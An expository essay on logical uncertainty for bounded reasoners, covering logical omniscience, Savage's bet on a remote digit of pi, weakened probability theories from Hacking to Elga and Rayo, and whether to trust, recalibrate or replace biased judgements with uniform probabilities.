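# Logical Uncertainty in Bounded Agents: Correcting Biased Judgement or Falling Back on Uniform Probabilities

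## Why a bounded agent cannot simply follow probability theory

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about a claim that logic or calculation already settles. The definition of pi determines every digit of its decimal expansion, but someone who has not calculated a very distant digit does not know what it is. A mathematician weighing a conjecture and an engineer guessing whether a long program will finish by morning are in the same position. They may have all the information they need, but they have not worked out the answer.

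Probability theory is the standard account of reasoning under uncertainty, but it deals with uncertainty about the world, such as dice, weather or diseases. It leaves no room for doubt about mathematics or computation. A bounded agent, a reasoner with limited time, memory or computing power, must hold opinions on these matters anyway, and it often knows that its opinions err in a particular direction.

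### What the axioms require

A credence is a degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone who is 80 per cent confident of rain has a credence of 0.8 in rain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the usual rules for the simple case in which an agent considers a finite list of possibilities, exactly one of which holds. Each possibility gets a non-negative number, the numbers sum to 1, and the credence in any claim is the sum of the numbers for the possibilities in which the claim is true. Credences that obey these rules are coherent. For example, credences of 0.7 in rain and 0.3 in no rain are coherent, but 0.75 and 0.3 are not, because they sum to 1.05.

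A logical truth holds in every possibility on the list, so its credence is the sum of all the credences, which is 1. A contradiction holds in none of them, so it gets 0. Logically equivalent claims hold in exactly the same possibilities, so they get the same credence, and if A entails B, then B gets at least as much credence as A. A tautology that fills ten pages gets 1, just as "It will rain or it will not" does, however hard it is to recognize as a logical truth. Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience. *Logical Induction* (2016), a paper on an algorithm for assigning credences to mathematical claims, traces the complaint about it back at least to I. J. Good in 1950.

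However, an agent that drops the axioms can accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Suppose the agent with credence 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its negation will pay up to 100 dollars times its credence for a bet that returns 100 dollars if it wins. It pays 75 dollars for a bet on the claim and 30 dollars for a bet on the negation. Exactly one of them wins, so the agent spends 105 dollars to get back 100.

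Another argument for coherence is based on accuracy, which can be measured with the Brier score. This is the squared difference between a credence and the truth value of the claim, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. A credence of 0.8 therefore scores 0.04 if the claim is true and 0.64 if it is false, and lower scores are better. Credences of 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its negation have a total score of 0.1525 if the claim is true and 1.0525 if it is false. The coherent credences 0.725 and 0.275 score slightly better in both cases, with totals of 0.15125 and 1.05125. The agent could have known this without knowing anything about the claim.

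Logical ignorance also causes errors in reasoning about the physical world. General relativity entails that the Sun bends light, and the eclipse observations of 1919 supported the theory because of this. When a Bayesian agent (one that follows the probability axioms and uses their rule to update on evidence) learns that light bends, it assigns zero probability to every possibility in which light does not bend and scales up the rest. The theory becomes more probable because it was false in all the eliminated possibilities. Someone who has not worked out what the theory entails still gives some credence to the impossible combination "relativity is true and light does not bend", and so misjudges how much the evidence supports the theory.

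### The remote digit of pi

The statistician Leonard Savage pointed out in *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967) that a person who has to bet money on a remote digit of pi must compute the digit to comply fully with the theory, which is wasteful if the computation costs more than the prize. Hacking answered Savage in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967) by weakening the theory, and observed that the problem applies to logical consequence in general, not just to the digits of pi.

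Suppose the prize for naming the digit is 10 dollars and computing it costs 20. A blind guess wins one time in ten, so it is worth 1 dollar, while computing the digit loses 10 dollars. The sensible bettor therefore guesses. But to value the guess at 1 dollar, the bettor must have a credence of 0.1 in each of the ten digits, and probability theory requires a credence of 1 in the right digit and 0 in the other nine.

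Adding a term for the effort of thinking would not fix the theory, because a calculation is valuable only to the extent that it improves the agent's choice. A coherent agent is already certain of the right digit, so calculating it cannot improve the choice, and the agent would never pay to do so. A real bettor, however, has to calculate the digit before it can be certain of it, as the theory requires.

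Savage asked whether one could allow for the effort of thinking or whether that would entail paradox. His worry about paradox is fair, because the bettor cannot relax the rules of probability for this digit and keep them everywhere else. Suppose the digit is 7 and the bettor has a credence of 0.1 that it is 3. Arithmetic refutes "the digit is 3", so that claim, taken together with arithmetic, entails every other claim, including that the bettor will win a billion dollars tonight. A claim must get at least as much credence as any claim that entails it, so the bettor should be at least 10 per cent confident of winning the billion.

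The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a weaker version of the axioms that lets an agent have no credence in a logical truth, but requires any credence it does have to be 1. This is reasonable for people who have never considered the question, but it doesn't help Savage's bettor, who has to bet money.

Another defence treats coherence as an ideal that real agents should approximate, much as a physicist starts from a frictionless surface. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* describes this strategy and the objections to it, including doubt that a reasoner without limits is even conceivable. A more practical objection for logical uncertainty is that the ideal credence in the right digit is 1, and an agent that doesn't know which digit is right can't follow advice to move towards that ideal.

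### Why more computing does not remove the problem

A faster machine brings an agent somewhat closer to logical omniscience, but some obstacles remain no matter how fast the machine is.

The philosopher Christopher Cherniak called the condition of any agent with a body and a location the "finitary predicament", and in 1986 he illustrated it with the task of checking one's beliefs for consistency. With 140 logically independent beliefs, there are 2^140 combinations of true and false, or about 1.4 × 10^42. (The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls these pairs of beliefs, but 140 beliefs make only 9,730 pairs.) A very fast supercomputer would need 20 billion years to check every combination, and doubling its speed would let it handle only one more belief in the same time.

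*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys the obstacles to a theory of agents that are part of the world they reason about. It argues that such an agent is smaller than its environment and so cannot store even one complete and accurate hypothesis about it, whereas Bayesian reasoning starts with many such hypotheses. The survey lists combining logic with probability among the open problems.

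There are cleverer methods than a truth table. Computer scientists call the general problem of checking whether credences are coherent probabilistic satisfiability, or PSAT. An agent's credences in compound claims built from n basic ones are coherent if a total weight of 1 can be spread over the 2^n combinations of true and false so that its credence in each claim equals the total weight of the combinations that make the claim true. *Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (2019) explains that, by a theorem of the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, credences are coherent exactly when they are safe from a Dutch book.

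PSAT is NP-complete, which means that a proposed solution is quick to check but nobody knows a method that finds solutions quickly in every case. *Coherence of probabilistic constraints on Nash equilibria* (2022) gives a short proof. If every credence is 1, the question becomes whether a set of logical formulas can all be true together, which is the original NP-complete problem, so PSAT is at least as hard. It is no harder, because whenever a suitable probability distribution exists, there is one small enough to write down and check quickly. If the agent also has conditional credences and its constraints combine different conditions, the problem moves into a class that computer scientists believe is harder. These results describe the worst case, and many small or orderly sets of credences are easy to check.

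An agent that passes the check may still have more than one permitted credence in a new claim. *De Finetti for mathematics undergraduates* (2021) describes a version of the task, going back to George Boole, of finding the permitted credences in a new claim from given credences in others. If the given credences are coherent, the permitted values form an interval, which may be a single point. For example, if an agent has a credence of 0.7 in A and 0.6 in B and knows of no logical connection between them, it may give "A and B" any credence from 0.3 to 0.6.

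When the language can express arithmetic, there is an obstacle that more time cannot remove. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) considers credences that respect what Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, can prove. Every theorem gets credence 1, and when the axioms prove that two claims exclude each other, the credence in "one or the other" is the sum of their credences. No computer program can produce such credences, even with unlimited time for each answer.

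Their proof uses the supposed program to build a procedure that Kurt Gödel showed to be impossible. The procedure goes through a list of all the sentences of arithmetic and accepts either each sentence or its negation, choosing one that has a positive credence jointly with everything accepted so far. There is always such a choice, because the two joint credences add up to the positive credence already reached, and a program can confirm that a number is above zero by computing it closely enough. The accepted sentences never conflict with the axioms, since a conflicting combination would have a credence of 0. The procedure would therefore answer every question in arithmetic consistently, which Gödel's first incompleteness theorem rules out. If the credences have to match truth in the ordinary whole numbers, and not just provability as in this proof, no formula of arithmetic can even define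 them.

Mercier and colleagues also construct coherent credences that are computable in the limit, meaning that for each sentence a program produces a series of estimates that converges to the right value. However, no one knows at any stage how close the current estimate is, or even whether it is too high or too low.

Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, explain why convergence is a weak guarantee. Coherent credences over arithmetic give 1 to the true output of every computation that finishes, so they describe a reasoner with unlimited time to think. A program that only converges to them can assign any credence to a claim, such as 99 per cent that the digit is 3, until the calculation is done, and then jump to 1 or 0. Savage's bettor needs a sensible credence before doing the computation, and a guarantee about the limit does not supply one.

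### Trust, correct or discard

An agent has to use judgement when a calculation would take too much time or computing power, and its judgement will have faults. Suppose an agent sees random whole numbers below one million and states, at a glance, its credence that each is prime. Arithmetic can settle every case, but the agent has no time to test for factors. Its raw judgement is the credence it states before allowing for its known errors.

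The base rate is the share of true claims in a class. For claims that a number below one million is prime, it is about 0.08, since there are 78,498 such primes. If the agent's credences in these claims average 0.20, it has an upward bias of 0.12. Its credences are also noisy if it gives the same number 0.15 in the morning and 0.25 in the afternoon for no reason. Averaging many judgements reduces the noise but not the bias.

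Calibration is how closely an agent's stated credences match the results. Suppose the agent gives each of 100 numbers a credence of 0.6 of being prime. It is well calibrated at that level if 60 of them are prime, and overconfident if only 30 are. A calibration curve records the share that turn out to be prime for each credence the agent states. Recalibration replaces the stated credence with that share, so in the overconfident case 0.6 becomes 0.3.

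Now the agent looks at a new number and its raw judgement is 0.6. It can trust that judgement. It can correct it to 0.3, in line with its record. Or it can discard it and give "prime" and "not prime" 0.5 each, an instance of the Principle of Indifference, the disputed rule that credences should be even unless there is a reason for them not to be (what counts as even depends on how the agent lists the possibilities). The average Brier score of each policy depends on how many of the numbers rated 0.6 are in fact prime from now on:

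| Policy | If 30 in 100 are prime | If 60 in 100 are prime |
|---|---|---|
| Trust: keep 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Correct: use 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| Discard: use 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If the agent's old record still holds, correcting its judgement scores best and trusting it scores worst. If the agent has improved, or the record came from a different kind of number, the order reverses. The uniform credence scores 0.25 in every case. Should a bounded agent that knows its judgement is imperfect trust that judgement, correct it, or discard it for uniform probabilities?

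A good answer must give accurate credences, and the fair test of accuracy is the average score over a class of claims like those the agent will face. Testing accuracy on a single mathematical claim would again require logical omniscience, because the most accurate credence is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false.

The requirement to avoid sure loss needs a similar adjustment. If the digit is 7, a bettor who gives all ten digits equal credence will pay 90 dollars for a bet that returns 100 if it is not 7, and is certain to lose. But an opponent must compute the digit to plan that trade, whereas anyone who can add can exploit credences of 0.75 and 0.30. A usable standard must specify how much computing the opponent may do, as logical induction does.

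The agent should also be able to learn. If it always assigns probability 0.5 to a number being prime, it will never make use of the fact that even numbers above 2 are not prime. Garrabrant and colleagues also want the agent to learn patterns before it can check them by calculation. For example, if a program can output 0 or 1 but never both, the agent should learn to assign the two outputs probabilities that sum to at most 1, even before anyone has run the program on that input.

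The method itself also has a cost. Savage's bettor wins 10 dollars for naming the right digit, so a guess with a 0.1 chance of being right is worth 1 dollar. A correction that takes 2 dollars' worth of computing is worthwhile only if it raises that chance to more than 0.3.

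## Probability theories that allow ignorance of logic

Savage's bettor wants to give each possible digit a credence of 0.1, but the probability axioms forbid it. Since the 1960s, philosophers and statisticians have proposed weaker theories that would let him, all of which have to loosen the requirement of logical omniscience. The hard part is loosening it for remote digits and unproved theorems while keeping it for easy cases. It is still a mistake, for example, to be more confident that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny.

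### Counting the cost of thought

The statistician I. J. Good let probabilities change through thinking alone, and called them evolving probabilities. A chess player can see the whole board, but might still give White a 0.6 chance of winning at first glance and 0.2 after ten minutes of analysis. Good combined this idea with type II rationality, which means choosing the act with the highest expected value after accounting for the time and effort spent thinking. The player should stop analysing when saving another minute on the clock is worth more than the likely improvement in the move from using it.

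This rule covers when to think, but not which half-finished opinions are reasonable for a player who stops early. It also leads to a regress, because working out whether more analysis is worthwhile takes time, and so does deciding whether to work that out. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, acknowledge the regress and accept that at some point an agent simply has to choose.

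### Coherence up to what the agent knows

Hacking's weaker theory replaces logical possibility with what he called personal possibility. A claim is personally possible for anyone who does not know it is false. An agent must be certain of a claim only if it knows the claim's negation is false, and must add the credences of two exclusive claims only if it knows they exclude each other. Savage's bettor does not know that "the digit is 3" is false, so a credence of 0.1 in it breaks no rule.

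Hacking did not require agents to know even the simplest consequences of what they know, because he thought such requirements would lead back to omniscience. Someone who knows A, and knows that if A then B, may therefore have no confidence in B. He still considered an agent at fault if a bookmaker who knows no more than the agent could guarantee it a loss. Ellery Eells objected in 1985 that such a bookmaker would also miss any inconsistency the agent had missed, so agents would count as rational as long as they were unaware of their mistakes. Skipper and Bjerring, in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents* (2020), agree and conclude that nothing in Hacking's theory reflects the logical ability of ordinary people.

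Dogramaci (2018), in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, tries to repair the theory by replacing what agents know with what they are in a position to know. On his account, your credence in a claim should be 1 if you are in a position to know it and are considering it, or ought to be. You can't escape this rule by refusing to draw an obvious conclusion. He also adds rules for reasoning. For example, if you are in a position to know that B is true if A is, but you have less credence in B than in A, you must use that knowledge to raise your credence in B or lower your credence in A.

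Dogramaci does not analyze "in a position to know", although almost everything depends on it. A conclusion one simple step away counts, but Fermat's Last Theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove, does not count for someone without a proof. A bounded agent will often face claims between these extremes, perhaps ten or twenty steps away.

### Smaller languages

Daniel Garber's *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983) addresses the puzzle of how evidence that is already known can support a new theory. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit drifts more than Newton's theory predicts. In 1915, Einstein showed that general relativity accounts for the drift, and physicists counted this as strong support for relativity. But they were already certain of the drift, and updating on something already certain changes no probabilities.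 They had discovered that the theory entails the drift, which a coherent agent would have known from the start.

Garber's solution is to treat "relativity entails the drift" as a separate basic sentence with its own credence. Suppose a physicist has a credence of 0.2 in relativity, and gives the entailment a probability of 0.6 if relativity is true and 0.3 if it is false. Her credence in the entailment is then 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.36, and when she finds the derivation, her credence in relativity rises to 0.12/0.36, or about 0.33. If the 0.6 and 0.3 were swapped, her credences would still be coherent, but the same discovery would lower her credence in relativity to about 0.11. Jeffrey's *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, from the same volume, added to Garber's treatment of old evidence.

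Garber limits the agent to a local language, containing only the sentences that matter to the problem at hand, and requires full coherence within it. This requirement is still too strong, because even a small language contains tautologies far too long for anyone to recognize. Skipper and Bjerring also think that Garber misdiagnoses the problem, since people fall short of logical omniscience because their resources for reasoning are limited, whatever language they reason in.

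Haim Gaifman, in *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements* (2004), narrows the demand further, requiring coherence only over a finite set of sentences. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.6 that 221 is prime and 0.5 that 13 × 17 is 221. If its set contains only these two sentences and no connection between them, the credences are coherent. Now suppose the agent adds the sentence "if 13 × 17 is 221, then 221 is not prime" and is certain of it. The first two credences can no longer sum to more than 1, so at least one must fall, but coherence doesn't determine which. A real agent can meet this demand, but considering one more sentence may make its credences incoherent.

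### Why obvious steps add up

Elga and Rayo show that a theory that gives each agent a single set of credences cannot compromise by requiring agents to respect obvious entailments and excusing them from the rest. In a proof where each line obviously entails the next, an agent who respects obvious entailments must be at least as confident in each line as in the one before it. The agent must therefore be at least as confident in the last line as in the first, however long the proof is. So an agent who respects every obvious step also respects every theorem that a chain of such steps can reach.

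Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.9 in some axioms and 0.5 in a theorem that follows from them in 100 steps. Its credence has to drop by 0.4 over the proof. If the drop is spread evenly, it is 0.004 a step, which is too small for the agent to notice at any single step.

Two recent models start from this result and represent logical ability in other ways. Skipper and Bjerring represent it in how credences change. They describe a state of mind by probabilities over "worlds", an idea they take from Jaakko Hintikka. Each world is little more than a list of sentences, which may be incomplete or contradictory, so some worlds are impossible. An agent can perform up to n steps of reasoning with a fixed set of rules. Reasoning adds to each list some sentences that follow from it within n steps, and each list keeps its probability. If A leads to B within n steps, an agent with a credence of x in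 A can reach a credence of at least x in B. The agent can also become certain of anything it can prove in n steps. These abilities don't imply logical omniscience, because two n-step inferences in a row may take more than n steps.

Elga and Rayo instead give an agent several coherent sets of credences, each for use in different circumstances. They compare it to someone who knows how to spell "dreamt" but cannot think of an English word ending in "mt" when a crossword asks for one, because the information is available for spelling the word but not for solving the clue. Their model requires the agent to understand "and", "or" and "not" only as applied to the sentences it is currently attending to. Thinking consists of attending to new sentences. The agent then updates all its credences on what this makes obvious, as it would on an observation.

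### A small puzzle in both models

In Elga and Rayo's example, Professor Moriarty's associate offers Dr Watson a ticket for £5 that pays £100 if a certain sentence is true. With S for "it is sunny" and W for "it is windy", the sentence is:

[(S and not W) or S] and [not (W and S) and ((S and W) or W)]

The first half amounts to S, the last part amounts to W, and the part between them denies that S and W are both true. The sentence is a contradiction, so the ticket is worthless, but Watson cannot see this at a glance.

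In Skipper and Bjerring's model, the number of steps depends on the rules. With a convenient set of rules, Watson supposes that the sentence is true and splits it into its two halves (two steps). He splits the second half too (two more), then reduces "(S and not W) or S" to S and "(S and W) or W" to W (two more). In the seventh step he combines S and W into "W and S", which contradicts "not (W and S)", and in the eighth he rejects the supposition. If he can take eight steps, he can become certain that the sentence is false.

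However, reasoning in this model only adds sentences to worlds. Suppose Watson began with a credence of 0.3 in Moriarty's sentence and 0.7 in its negation. After eight steps his credence in the negation is 1, but his credence in the sentence is still 0.3, because the worlds that listed the sentence still list it. If he bets according to that credence, he will pay up to £30 for the ticket. A rule that removed openly contradictory worlds would fix this, but Skipper and Bjerring's definitions do not include one.

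Elga and Rayo's model avoids this problem. To show that it is consistent, they construct starting credences that treat every sentence, simple or complex, as an independent toss of a fair coin. Applied to one possible train of thought, these give the following credences:

| Watson attends to | What becomes obvious | Credence in the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| The whole sentence | Nothing about its parts | 1/2 |
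| Its two halves | The sentence needs both | 1/4 |
| "not (W and S)"; "(S and W) or W" | The second half needs both | 1/8 |
| "S and not W"; S | The first half needs only one | 3/16 |
| S; "not W" | "S and not W" needs both | 1/8 |
| "S and W"; W | "(S and W) or W" needs only one | 3/16 |
| S; W | "S and W" and "W and S" need both | 1/8 |
| "W and S" | "not (W and S)" is true only if this is false | 0 |

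The ticket looks worth buying whenever Watson's credence is above 0.05, so he will waste his £5 if he stops before the last row. Good's type II rationality applies here. At a credence of 1/8, the ticket has an expected profit of £7.50. If Watson thinks that one more thought would settle the question, he expects to buy a winning ticket one time in eight, for an average profit of about £11.88. The thought is therefore worth up to £4.38 to him.

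Elga and Rayo treat the choice of what to think about as one more decision to make by expected value. Skipper and Bjerring's model covers only what an agent can infer. They defend this limit by comparing inference with gathering evidence. They argue that an agent that drew every conclusion it could would fill its mind with trivialities, and they doubt that a formal theory should pick out the useful conclusions.

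The fragmented model is still too demanding in places. Dogramaci pointed out to Elga and Rayo that a poker player might correctly give the next card a 4/52 chance of being an ace, 13/52 of being a heart and 1/52 of being both, without immediately assigning 16/52 to "an ace or a heart". Under the model, this is a failure. Elga and Rayo accept the point, and expect that a realistic account of what is obvious to people would be too messy to fit in a short definition.

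The model also represents ignorance of logic as ignorance about how words like "and" work, which seems wrong for mathematics. Gottlob Frege's mistake about sets, for example, was not a mistake about language. Elga and Rayo reply that having a belief is being disposed to act, speak and reason in certain ways. Their model can capture Frege's dispositions without assigning a probability to an impossible fact about sets.

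### The objection from sure loss

Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane criticized relaxations of the axioms in *What Kind of Uncertainty Is That?* (2012). In their 2019 slides, *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, they divide existing replies to Savage into two strategies. One relaxes the closure conditions, which require an agent with credences in A and B to also have credences in "A and B", "not A" and so on.

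Leaving compound sentences off the bettor's list does not help in de Finetti's betting game, because a mathematical quantity is a constant there. Even if the list contains only "the digit is 3", a bettor with a credence of 0.1 will pay for a ticket that is certain to lose if the digit is 7.

This is decisive against a theory that only shortens the list. But Garber's theory and both of the later models also add possibilities. Garber's, for example, allows an entailment to hold or fail regardless of whether it holds logically. If the agent's possibilities include one in which the digit is 3, the bet can win, so the loss is no longer certain from the agent's point of view. The theory then has to specify which possibilities the agent should already have ruled out, or Eells's complaint against Hacking applies again. Elga and Rayo have an answer for sentences the agent is attending to, although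 the poker player example shows that it is too strict.

The other strategy in the slides is Good's "statistician's stooge", an assistant who knows the details of a problem and passes on only some of them. If the stooge tells the bettor only that there is a digit from 0 to 9 to guess, a probability of 0.1 for each digit is coherent. Seidenfeld and colleagues note that this breaks the requirement of total evidence, the rule that agents should use everything they know. The bettor may lose little when guessing a random digit of pi, but an agent asked whether a number is prime would do badly if the stooge hid the fact that the number is even. Seidenfeld and colleagues would rather keep the axioms and measure how badly an agent's credences violate them.

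### Whether omniscience is an ideal

Some philosophers see no need to weaken the axioms, because they think ideal rationality includes logical omniscience. Dogramaci discusses two defences of this view and rejects both.

David Christensen (2004) imagines a hiker, Kelly, who is confident that anyone near a grizzly cub is in danger and that she is near one, but is not confident that she is in danger. This is clearly a failure of rationality. Christensen argues that an agent with no failures of this kind would be logically omniscient. Declan Smithies (2015) argues that everyone has justification for believing every logical truth, because the logical facts themselves provide it. He also argues that an ideally rational agent believes whatever it has justification for believing.

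Dogramaci replies that an agent could obey every norm of rationality and still have a slow mind and a poor memory, because calculating slowly is not irrational. Kelly's case is special because she ought to care whether she is in danger. Most logical consequences are not worth anyone's attention, and Dogramaci agrees with Gilbert Harman (1986) that a rational person avoids cluttering the mind with them. Smithies's justification would then permit us to believe every logical truth but not require us to.

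He answers the accuracy argument for coherence in a similar way. Believing every logical truth would be accurate, but this does not show that someone with no proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is irrational to doubt it.

The point about clutter is convincing for consequences that don't interest the agent, but it does not apply to Savage's bettor, who has money on the digit and so has a reason to be interested in it. For this case Dogramaci has to rely on the other condition, that the bettor is not in a position to know the digit without a calculation.

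A bounded agent does not need to settle this dispute. In another of Elga and Rayo's cases, Moriarty will set off a bomb unless Watson solves a hard logic problem within seconds, but Moriarty has carelessly left the answer on a note. Even someone who thinks an ideal agent would already know the answer should agree that, given his limits, Watson is sensible to read the note.

### Which number to assign

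All of these theories permit a credence between 0 and 1 in an undecided theorem, but they put few limits on its value. Hacking's bettor could give "the digit is 3" a credence of 0.9 if his other credences fit with it. Garber's physicist can choose the probabilities that determine whether a derivation supports her theory or counts against it. In Skipper and Bjerring's model, the agent's credences after any amount of reasoning depend on the probabilities it initially gave its worlds.

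Elga and Rayo's coin tosses produce definite probabilities, though Elga and Rayo use them only to show that their model is possible. The result is good for Savage's digit, where each of the ten claims starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.1 when the bettor takes into account that exactly one is true. But the same coin tosses give a credence of 0.5 that a random number below one million is prime, when only about 8 per cent of such numbers are.

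## Uniform probabilities as the fallback

An agent that distrusts its own judgement can avoid using it by giving every possibility the same credence. Pierre-Simon Laplace built his theory of chance on this idea in 1814. He divided events into cases about which "we may be equally undecided", and took the probability of an event to be the share of those cases in which it happens. John Maynard Keynes later named this rule the principle of indifference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* states that if no evidence favours one possibility over another, the principle gives them the same probability.

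If all you know is that a prize is behind one of three doors, the principle of indifference gives each door a probability of 1/3. Meacham (2013), in *Impermissive Bayesianism*, reports that people accept the principle partly because such verdicts seem right, and partly because they think an agent's first credences should be even-handed and not prejudge what the data will show. He finds the defences he examines unpersuasive.

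The principle must be reworded before it can apply to logical claims. The definition of pi is conclusive evidence for the value of even a remote digit, so the condition cannot be that the agent has no evidence. The natural version for a bounded agent is to give all the answers equal credence when nothing it has worked out so far favours one of them. Applying this rule takes almost no computation.

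### The worst-case argument

The best argument for uniform credences is that they minimise the worst-case Brier score. A credence of 1/2 scores 0.25 whether the claim is true or false, so an agent that always uses it scores 0.25 even if its raw judgement always favours the wrong answer. Any other credence is more than 1/2 away from either 0 or 1, so it scores worse than 0.25 in one of the two cases. If the claim is false, for example, a credence of 0.6 scores 0.36 and a credence of 0.9 scores 0.81.

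The same holds for longer lists. If the bettor gives each of the ten digits 0.1, the ten Brier scores add up to 0.90 whichever digit is right. If he moves to 0.19 for 7 and 0.09 for each of the others, the total is 0.729 if the digit is 7 and 0.929 if it is not. In general, the total is 1, plus the sum of the squared credences, minus twice the credence in the right digit. Unequal credences have a larger sum of squares than equal ones and leave at least one digit below 0.1, so the total exceeds 0.90 if that digit is right.

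In *Accuracy, Risk, and the Principle of Indifference* (2016), Pettigrew extends this argument to a broad range of accuracy measures. If an agent has no evidence and its credences aren't uniform, it risks more inaccuracy than it has to. To conclude that the agent should have uniform credences, Pettigrew also needs a rule of choice. He uses Maximin, Abraham Wald's rule of picking the option whose worst outcome is least bad. *Laws of Credence and Laws of Choice* (2017) focuses on this reliance on Maximin and examines how much the choice of rule matters.

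Maximin is extremely cautious. Suppose one option yields either 1 or slightly more than 1, and another yields either slightly less than 1 or 1,000. Maximin requires the first, because its worst outcome is slightly better. Pettigrew (2021), in *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality*, uses an example of this kind, calls such caution "certainly not mandatory", and rejects his earlier argument.

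He now allows a family of rules that give some weight to better outcomes. The simplest, due to Leonid Hurwicz, gives a weight w to the best case and 1 − w to the worst. For a single yes-or-no claim, calculus shows that the best credence is still 1/2 as long as w is 1/2 or less. If w is 0.7, the best credences are 0.7 and 0.3, and the agent may choose either. So in this simple case, uniform credences are best even for an agent that isn't extremely cautious, as long as it doesn't give the best case more weight than the worst.

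A more serious limit for a bounded agent is that Pettigrew intends these rules for choosing an agent's first credences, when it has no probabilities to work with. Once evidence comes in, he has the agent update in the usual Bayesian way. An agent that knows a base rate, or has a record of its own errors, already has probabilities to work with and can compare average scores. The guaranteed 0.25 is most useful when the record is no guide, for example when an opponent picks claims the agent is likely to get wrong.

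### One question, several lists

An agent asked whether the trillionth prime ends in 7 assigns a credence of 1/2 if it lists the possibilities as "yes" and "no", and 1/10 if it lists the ten digits. If it remembers that a large prime cannot be even or end in 5, only 1, 3, 7 and 9 remain, and it assigns 1/4.

The same problem arises for physical quantities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. Spreading probability evenly over side lengths gives a probability of 1/2 that the next cube has a side of at most half a foot. Such a cube has a face area of at most a quarter of a square foot and a volume of at most an eighth of a cubic foot, so spreading probability evenly over areas gives 1/4, and spreading it evenly over volumes gives 1/8.

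In his 2016 argument, Pettigrew told the agent to use the finest list of possibilities its concepts allow. This does not help with the prime. If the agent lists all hundred possibilities for the last two digits, ten of them end in 7, which gives 1/10 again. If it then removes the endings that a large prime cannot have, forty remain, ten of them ending in 7, which gives 1/4. Only removing the impossible endings changes the answer, whether the agent lists one digit or two. Number theory supports 1/4, since primes divide almost evenly among the four possible last digits, but an agent has to do some arithmetic to find the list that gives this answer.

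Norton (2008), in *Ignorance and Indifference*, draws the stronger conclusion that no probability distribution can represent complete ignorance. Someone with no idea about the digit should be as unsure of "it is 7 or 9" as of "it is 7" and of "it is 9". But the probability of "it is 7 or 9" must be the sum of the other two, so all three can be equal only if they are 0. Some critics of the principle prefer a range of probabilities for this reason.

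If an agent falls back on uniform probabilities because it distrusts its own judgement, someone still has to choose the list of possibilities. If the agent chooses it, the agent is relying on its judgement again, at a point where this is harder to notice.

### Claims with known connections

An agent could try to avoid the choice by treating every claim as a separate yes-or-no question and giving it probability 1/2. Let A be "the trillionth digit of pi is odd" and B be "the two-trillionth digit of pi is odd". The agent would then give 1/2 to A, to B and to "A and B". But it knows of no connection between A and B and regards them as independent, so it should give "A and B" 1/4.

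Those three credences are coherent only if the agent gives "A and not B" a credence of 0, which would make it certain that if one digit is odd, so is the other. But the rule gives "A and not B" 1/2 as well. The credences are then incoherent, because the two ways for A to be true add up to 1 while A itself has 1/2. The error is larger for longer conjunctions. For ten such digits, "all ten are odd" should get 1/1024 but still gets 1/2.

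Elga and Rayo's Watson starts with much the same probabilities of 1/2, but he corrects them as he attends to the parts of a sentence. An agent that stays at 1/2 regardless of what it notices is ignoring logic it already knows.

### Known base rates

The prime number theorem implies that about 1 in ln N numbers near a large number N is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Near 10^100, that is about 1 in 230. An agent that assigns probability 1/2 to "this number is prime" for each of 230 consecutive numbers in that range expects 115 primes and will typically find about one. It will also pay up to 50 dollars for a ticket that returns 100 dollars if a random number in that range is prime, although the ticket is worth about 43 cents. Its average Brier score is 0.25, while a credence of 1/230 scores about 0.004.

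A defender can fairly reply that the principle applies only when the agent has no evidence, and that a base rate is evidence. But then the principle rarely applies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it doubtful that a complete lack of evidence ever occurs outside artificial examples, since we know a lot even about coins. In mathematics, understanding the question usually gives an agent some evidence. Half of all whole numbers are even, and a third of the rest are divisible by 3, so anyone who knows what a prime is can lower their probability that a number is prime to 1/3 in a few seconds.

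Even a badly biased judgement can do better than 1/2 here. The agent described earlier had credences averaging 0.20 for random numbers below one million, of which about 8 per cent are prime. If it gave 0.20 every time, its average Brier score would be about 0.09, against 0.25 for the uniform credence. A bias is therefore reason to discard a judgement only if it is large enough to make the judgement worse than 1/2, and an agent that can measure its bias that well can probably correct it by recalibrating.

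### Confirmed cases that teach nothing

Suppose an agent faces ten similar claims, such as ten cases of a conjecture. There are 2^10 = 1,024 ways for them to be true or false, and the agent gives each a probability of 1/1,024. It then checks nine of the claims and finds them all true. Two equally probable combinations remain, one with the tenth claim true and one with it false, so the agent's credence in the tenth claim is still 1/2.

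Rudolf Carnap met this problem when he tried to build a logic of induction in 1950. He solved it by spreading probability evenly over the possible totals of true claims. With ten claims, there are eleven totals, from 0 to 10. Each total gets 1/11, divided equally among the combinations that produce it. Only one combination makes all ten claims true, so it gets 1/11. Ten combinations make exactly nine true, so each gets 1/110, including the one in which only the tenth claim is false. Once the first nine claims are confirmed, only the all-true combination and that one remain, with weights of 1/11 and 1/110, so the credence in the tenth claim is 10/11.

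Laplace's rule of succession gives the same result. After N successes and no failures, the probability of another success is (N + 1)/(N + 2).

In *Learning is a Risky Business*, Myrvold (2017) argued against Pettigrew that if it should be possible to learn from experience, that is a reason to reject the extreme caution that leads to uniform credences. Giving some weight to the best case allows some learning, but in his view not the kind one would expect.

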